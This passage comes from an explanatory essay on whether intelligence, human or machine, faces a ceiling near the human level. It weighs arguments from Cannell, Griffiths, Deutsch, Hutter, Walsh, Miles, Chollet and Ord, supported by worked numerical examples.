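One objection applies even to ordinary wires. In a prize contest on Cannell's claims, described in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one of the winners worked out how much energy a commercially available coaxial cable loses. If 1 watt of signal enters a cable 100 metres long, 0.094 watts comes out and the other 0.906 becomes heat. In theory, the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

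0.906 ÷ (160 billion × 100,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's minimum was about 10⁻¹⁴, nearly 180 times as much. The example shows that Cannell's figure is not a minimum for wires in general. It doesn't show that engineers could make tiny wires this efficient, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip or a brain. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it but still thought that many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

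Even if Cannell is right about energy, efficiency limits intelligence only when energy is scarce. A hominin whose brain needed a thousand times as much food would have starved, but a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour to run at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The brain's efficiency is good evidence that selection favoured saving energy, which fits the earlier evidence about food, but it is weak evidence of how intelligent a machine with more energy could be.

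A critic attributed to Cannell the view that AI can't go far beyond people because people are already near the limit, but Cannell denied believing this. His essay estimates that someone who understood how the brain learns could train a thousand brain-sized agents in about a month, for about $1 million. He used the efficiency argument to predict that AI would improve gradually, because software running on existing chips could not suddenly become millions of times more efficient.

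### How limits shaped human intelligence

Some of what people think of as intelligence may be a way of coping with the brain's constraints. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that limits on time, computation and communication have each shaped how people think.

Even a long human life provides less than a million hours of experience, so people need to learn from a few examples. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have survived long enough to learn. Learning from so few examples requires good starting assumptions, some of which evolution supplies.

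Limited computation encourages people to break problems into parts. Computer calculations have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the solutions form a huge table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Go experts have similarly found some machine moves alien, because they could not see what goal the moves served.

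Limited communication explains the third group of abilities. People can't copy what they know into another person's brain, so they rely on language, teaching and writing. A machine that could share its memories directly would have less need for any of these.

Griffiths acknowledges that the same limits apply to every animal, so they can't by themselves explain why people became so much more capable than chimpanzees. His account is more useful as a warning about comparing machines with people. A machine might solve a problem better than people without dividing it into steps, and it might be poor at something people had to be good at, such as learning quickly.

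Early large language models needed far more text than people do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 400 billion tokens. Cannell counted these as roughly 100 billion words, compared with about 10 billion in a person's lifetime. The lifetime figure is generous, since it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Extrapolating from models of that period, he estimated that a model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. He suggested this was partly because people can also see and touch the things words describe.

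Machines also needed much more practice at Go. Cannell estimates that a professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached champion level after the equivalent of about 400,000. By his description of its training, its successor AlphaZero needed 4 million, a hundred times as many as a professional. He gives AlphaZero's total as only 40,000, but this seems to be a slip, because he describes 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions in each, or 400 million positions, and assumes 100 positions a game. AlphaZero could play so many games because it played at a computer's speed and aging didn't limit its practice.

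### Must a system trained on human work stop at human level?

Language models learn largely from what people have written, so one might expect them to become no better than the people they imitate. That would be true of a perfect imitation of one person. A system that learns from many people can do better, because they make different mistakes. If three doctors each diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right in

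0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90 per cent

of cases. A system that learned to agree with the majority would outperform all three. If the doctors all made the same mistakes, for instance because they had studied the same faulty textbook, it would do no better than they did.

In the ImageNet test of image recognition, a person or program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. According to Cannell, trained people included the correct label up to 95 per cent of the time, while the best systems of 2021 did so about 99 per cent of the time. Those systems had learned from about a million photographs that people had labelled. People had also labelled the test photographs, so part of a high score could come from predicting how people use labels.

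A system can also learn without human examples. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts its choices to favour the moves that led to wins. The rules determine which side won, so nobody has to know the best move. The copies improve as the program does, so it always has an opponent of its own strength.

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and no human games. In 2017 it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, which showed that in Go a program could surpass top human players without learning from human games.

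Some subjects have no opponent to beat, but a computer can check their answers. It can run a piece of code to see whether it works, or verify each step of a formal proof. A system can then make many attempts at a problem, keep the ones that pass and learn from them. It can improve this way even on problems nobody has solved, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained partly in this way, solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The three included one that only five contestants solved. But people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the program took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

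These examples refute the claim that training on human work always stops a system at human level. A weaker version could still be true, because both methods depend on quick and reliable feedback, which some subjects don't provide. A machine can play millions of games of Go in the time it takes to learn whether one economic policy worked, and no program can verify that a novel is good. In such subjects a system may have to rely more on human examples and judgement. But people learn from one another's work too, and have the same difficulty telling whether their own policies and novels are better than their teachers'.

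## Could intelligence itself top out near the human level?

A machine that avoided every limit of neurons would still face any limit that applies to all minds. Such a limit wouldn't depend on food, birth or wiring, so the evidence about brains can't rule it out. Several arguments suggest, for different reasons, that there could be a limit not far above the human level.

### People as universal explainers

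The physicist David Deutsch writes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such" (quoted in a reader's comment on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, 2022). Deutsch thinks people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. In his view, another mind might think faster or remember more, but it could never have an idea that people couldn't understand.

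Part of Deutsch's argument is about hardware. He told the podcaster Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, that a brain can in principle run any program a computer can, given enough time and storage. The only hardware limits on a mind are therefore speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

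The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that more of either couldn't supply, he argues, then part of the world can't be explained, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

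But quantum theory isn't supernatural, although no chimpanzee will ever explain it. Something could likewise make sense to another mind and not to us. Deutsch answers that our ancestors became able to explain things in a single jump, which chimpanzees never made, and that there is no higher level to reach. The argument depends on this claim, which he has not proved. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is.

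The point about hardware doesn't settle the matter either. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human mind. If so, apes and people differ mainly in the programs their brains run, and there might be a better program than ours. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, Deutsch said that no program could be more than a general intelligence, because none can compute more than a universal Turing machine. But that limit applies equally to a chess beginner and a grandmaster, so we can't use it to work out how much better one mind can be than another.

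### Is "only speed and memory" a small concession?

Deutsch grants that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, the number of possible trips is

29! ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10³⁰

A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to finish, and one a thousand times as fast would still need ten times the age of the universe. Solving the problem this way is possible in principle, even for someone with a pencil, but not in practice.

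A method from 1962 avoids most of this work by storing the best route through each group of cities, so it never has to find the same route twice. It takes about 30² × 2³⁰, or 10¹², steps, which the slower computer could do in 16 minutes. Fox concludes that an intelligent machine might likewise reduce the work a problem takes. Deutsch could fairly reply that people discovered the 1962 method and others can learn it. Even so, a mind that discovered such methods in an afternoon instead of years would be more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

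Speed alone would also make an enormous difference. A mind that worked a thousand times as fast as a person could do 40 years of work in 15 days. Elliot Temple, a writer who shares Deutsch's view, says that a machine with a thousand times the brain's computing power would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. That may be an underestimate when each step of reasoning depends on the one before, because a thousand people can't divide up that kind of work.

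More memory could change what a mind understands as well as how quickly it works. One commenter on the forum post points out that a small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without any idea what they were for. An adult who checked a long proof one line at a time might never see why it worked, because that would require holding too much of it in mind at once. Deutsch expects people to eventually have add-ons for their brains, but someone with them would be well above the present human level, so this reply implies that a higher level is possible.

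The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because both of them are universal explainers. This is a little unfair, since Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand, not who wins. But a mind that beat us at everything we tried would matter a great deal, even if it could explain all its moves to us afterwards.

Patel asked about the 21 to 24 per cent of American adults who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thinks that those without brain damage could learn quantum computing if they first acquired the culture it belongs to. Even if he is right, people who are all universal explainers can still differ greatly in what they can do, so being a universal explainer sets no limit on how far another mind could surpass a typical adult.

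### A maximum score

A mathematical argument for a ceiling comes from Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and uses a measure that gives every agent a score:

Υ = the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all environments

Here V is how well the agent is expected to do in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most. The weights add up to no more than one, so no agent can score above one.

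An imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. AIXI would need infinite computation, so real machines could get closer to its score but never reach it.

This bound follows from how the measure works and doesn't show how close people are to it, just as the maximum mark on an exam doesn't show how well the class did. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of his scale, though he can't rule it out.

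He illustrates the bound with games. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player never loses, and most adults can learn to play perfectly. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end, but this takes far too much computation. People are well below the ceiling in chess, because programs beat the best human players. So a ceiling can be at the human level in one task and far above it in another.

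Even a mind near the top of such a scale could leave a lot of room for improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares two ways to measure reliability. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 steps, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time about once in 1,000. The better system is ahead by less than one percentage point, yet it goes ten times as long between mistakes. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. The chances of success are

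0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 23,000

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Hutter similarly argues that in a competition, a tiny difference in score could decide who survives, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. So even if people had 99 per cent of the maximum score, more intelligence could still be useful.

### Why a limit might be close

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that any thinking machine will face limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light, and others may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example of the second kind is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brains that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is at or near such a limit, but little reason to think the limit must be far beyond it.

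Walsh is arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence, not against machines that surpass people, which he expected within 30 or 40 years. He points out that a system could improve forever and still have a maximum. If its first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

However many times it improves, it will never be more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

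Walsh's warning about limits is fair, but it gives no reason to expect one near the human level. Dunbar's number depends on brain size, so it limits primates, not minds in general. It would also be a coincidence if food, childbirth or wiring had stopped our brains from growing just below an unrelated limit on intelligence. Walsh also warns against treating human intelligence as a special point, because Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had believed. That argument counts against a ceiling at our level as much as against a takeoff there.

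In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in Philosophy Now, Miles makes the bolder claim that aliens would be about as intelligent as we are, because evolution would run into the same two ceilings on any planet. He thinks the first comes from cheating. In most social animals, cleverer individuals are better at it, so groups have to stay small, and the need to hold a group together limits intelligence. Humans got past this ceiling when language and shared ideas allowed groups of thousands or millions. But culture then took over from natural selection, he argues, and this created the second ceiling by removing the pressure to become smarter.

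But culture didn't stop natural selection. Many adults can digest milk because the ability spread after people began to keep cattle, and the studies of Icelanders described earlier found selection against gene variants linked to schooling. Even if selection for intelligence did stop once culture began, another species might already have been cleverer than us at that point. Miles's argument also covers only what evolution produces, not minds that people design, and he accepts that research may aim beyond the human level. If he is right, our intelligence stopped rising because selection stopped favouring it, which isn't evidence of a hard ceiling.

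### Problems that extra intelligence barely helps with

Some problems limit how well any mind can do. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of 20 minutes, it has an even chance of decaying in the next 20 minutes. As far as physicists know, nothing about the atom reveals whether it will, so a child who knows the half-life can predict the outcome as well as any possible mind.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are different because they follow rules, but small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is useful for ten. Halving the starting error then adds only two days:

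| Starting error compared with today's | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| The same | 10 |
| Half | 12 |
| A tenth | 17 |
| A thousandth | 30 |
| A millionth | 50 |

A forecaster with measurements a million times as accurate could predict only five times as far ahead. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. A more intelligent forecaster might not even get better measurements, since those depend on instruments. But intelligence can help in other ways, such as designing a good sea wall, which doesn't require knowing the date of the next storm.

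Walsh also points to problems that need too much computation. With the 1962 method, a computer a thousand times as fast could find the shortest route through only about 39 cities in the time the slower one takes for 30. A delivery company is usually happy with a route a few per cent longer than the shortest, and quick methods can find one for thousands of stops. Walsh accepts that such shortcuts help, but some problems are hard even to approximate well.

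Experiments can also take a long time, however fast the scientist thinks. Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker both made this point in their discussion with Walker. Suppose a new treatment takes one year to plan and five years to test on patients. A mind a thousand times as fast could plan it in about nine hours, but that would only shorten the project from six years to about five.

Slow experiments limit how much time faster thinking can save, but better judgement about what to test could save much more. Suppose each treatment takes six years to test, and people have to try ten, one after another, before finding one that works. They would need 60 years. A mind that chose well enough to succeed on its second attempt would need only 12, even if it thought no faster than they did.

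These limits are real, and people have already reached them in some tasks, but they don't combine into a single ceiling for intelligence. The randomness of radioactive decay, for example, doesn't limit how well a mind can write software or prove theorems.

### Does intelligence depend on its environment?

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that no mind is intelligent in general, because every mind suits a particular body and surroundings. In a 2017 essay he asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also thinks what people achieve depends mostly on their civilisation, so a single brain, however powerful, would soon run into the limits of its environment. Pinker similarly describes intelligence as a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments, and perhaps not in others.

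The mathematical "no free lunch" theorem seems to support Chollet, but it describes a world without patterns. Suppose someone sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. If every possible continuation is equally likely, any guess is right half the time, and no method of prediction is better than another. Our world does have patterns, so some methods work better in nearly all the environments a mind will meet. Hutter's measure reflects this by giving simpler environments more weight. He also argues that much more intelligent people or machines would probably do better than humans in an even wider range of environments.

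Deutsch offers another reply, although he doesn't believe in superhuman minds. Manufacturers once built special circuits for washing machines, but they switched to general-purpose chips when those became cheaper. He adds that nobody can know in advance which knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, a machine designed to find new sources of electricity could not have invented nuclear power if it couldn't think about uranium. Specialisation is often efficient, as Pinker points out, but a general mind has the advantage when nobody knows what the solution will involve.

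Chollet is right that a brilliant person born 20,000 years ago could not have built a computer. But the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores suggests that the limits an environment sets on intelligence rise as the environment improves. A machine's environment could still limit it, but there is no reason that limit should be the level of a typical adult.

Chollet's later work also changes what a ceiling would mean. As Ord explains, Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a machine that reached superhuman skill with a million times as much practice as a person might count as less intelligent than the person. Chollet has also pointed out that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, so a perfect score would not show that someone had reached the highest possible intelligence.

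### Six kinds of ceiling

A machine could stop improving for reasons that have nothing to do with the limits of intelligence. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that AI systems might reach as they improve themselves:

| What sets the ceiling | Ord's reason | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner has to do experiments and can lose an unfair game | Nothing |
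| Available resources | Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | More energy and matter |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Different hardware |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best possible program | A different algorithm |
| Training data | Much human knowledge is not in words | New data |
| The starting system | An AI may lack what it needs to keep improving | A better starting system |

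Only the limit set by intelligence itself is a hard ceiling. The others depend on what a system has or how it works, much as the brain's design limit depends on neurons. Ord warns that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume the improvement would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, even though it could stop much earlier.

If machines trained on human writing stopped improving near the human level, researchers could mistake a shortage of useful text for a limit on intelligence. They could test whether the limit was real by changing the data, hardware or algorithm, though several failures would not prove that every alternative would fail. In speech recognition, an earlier plateau proved temporary. Walsh quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that neural networks had once failed to break records at recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough".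 Larger networks and more data later produced dramatic improvements.
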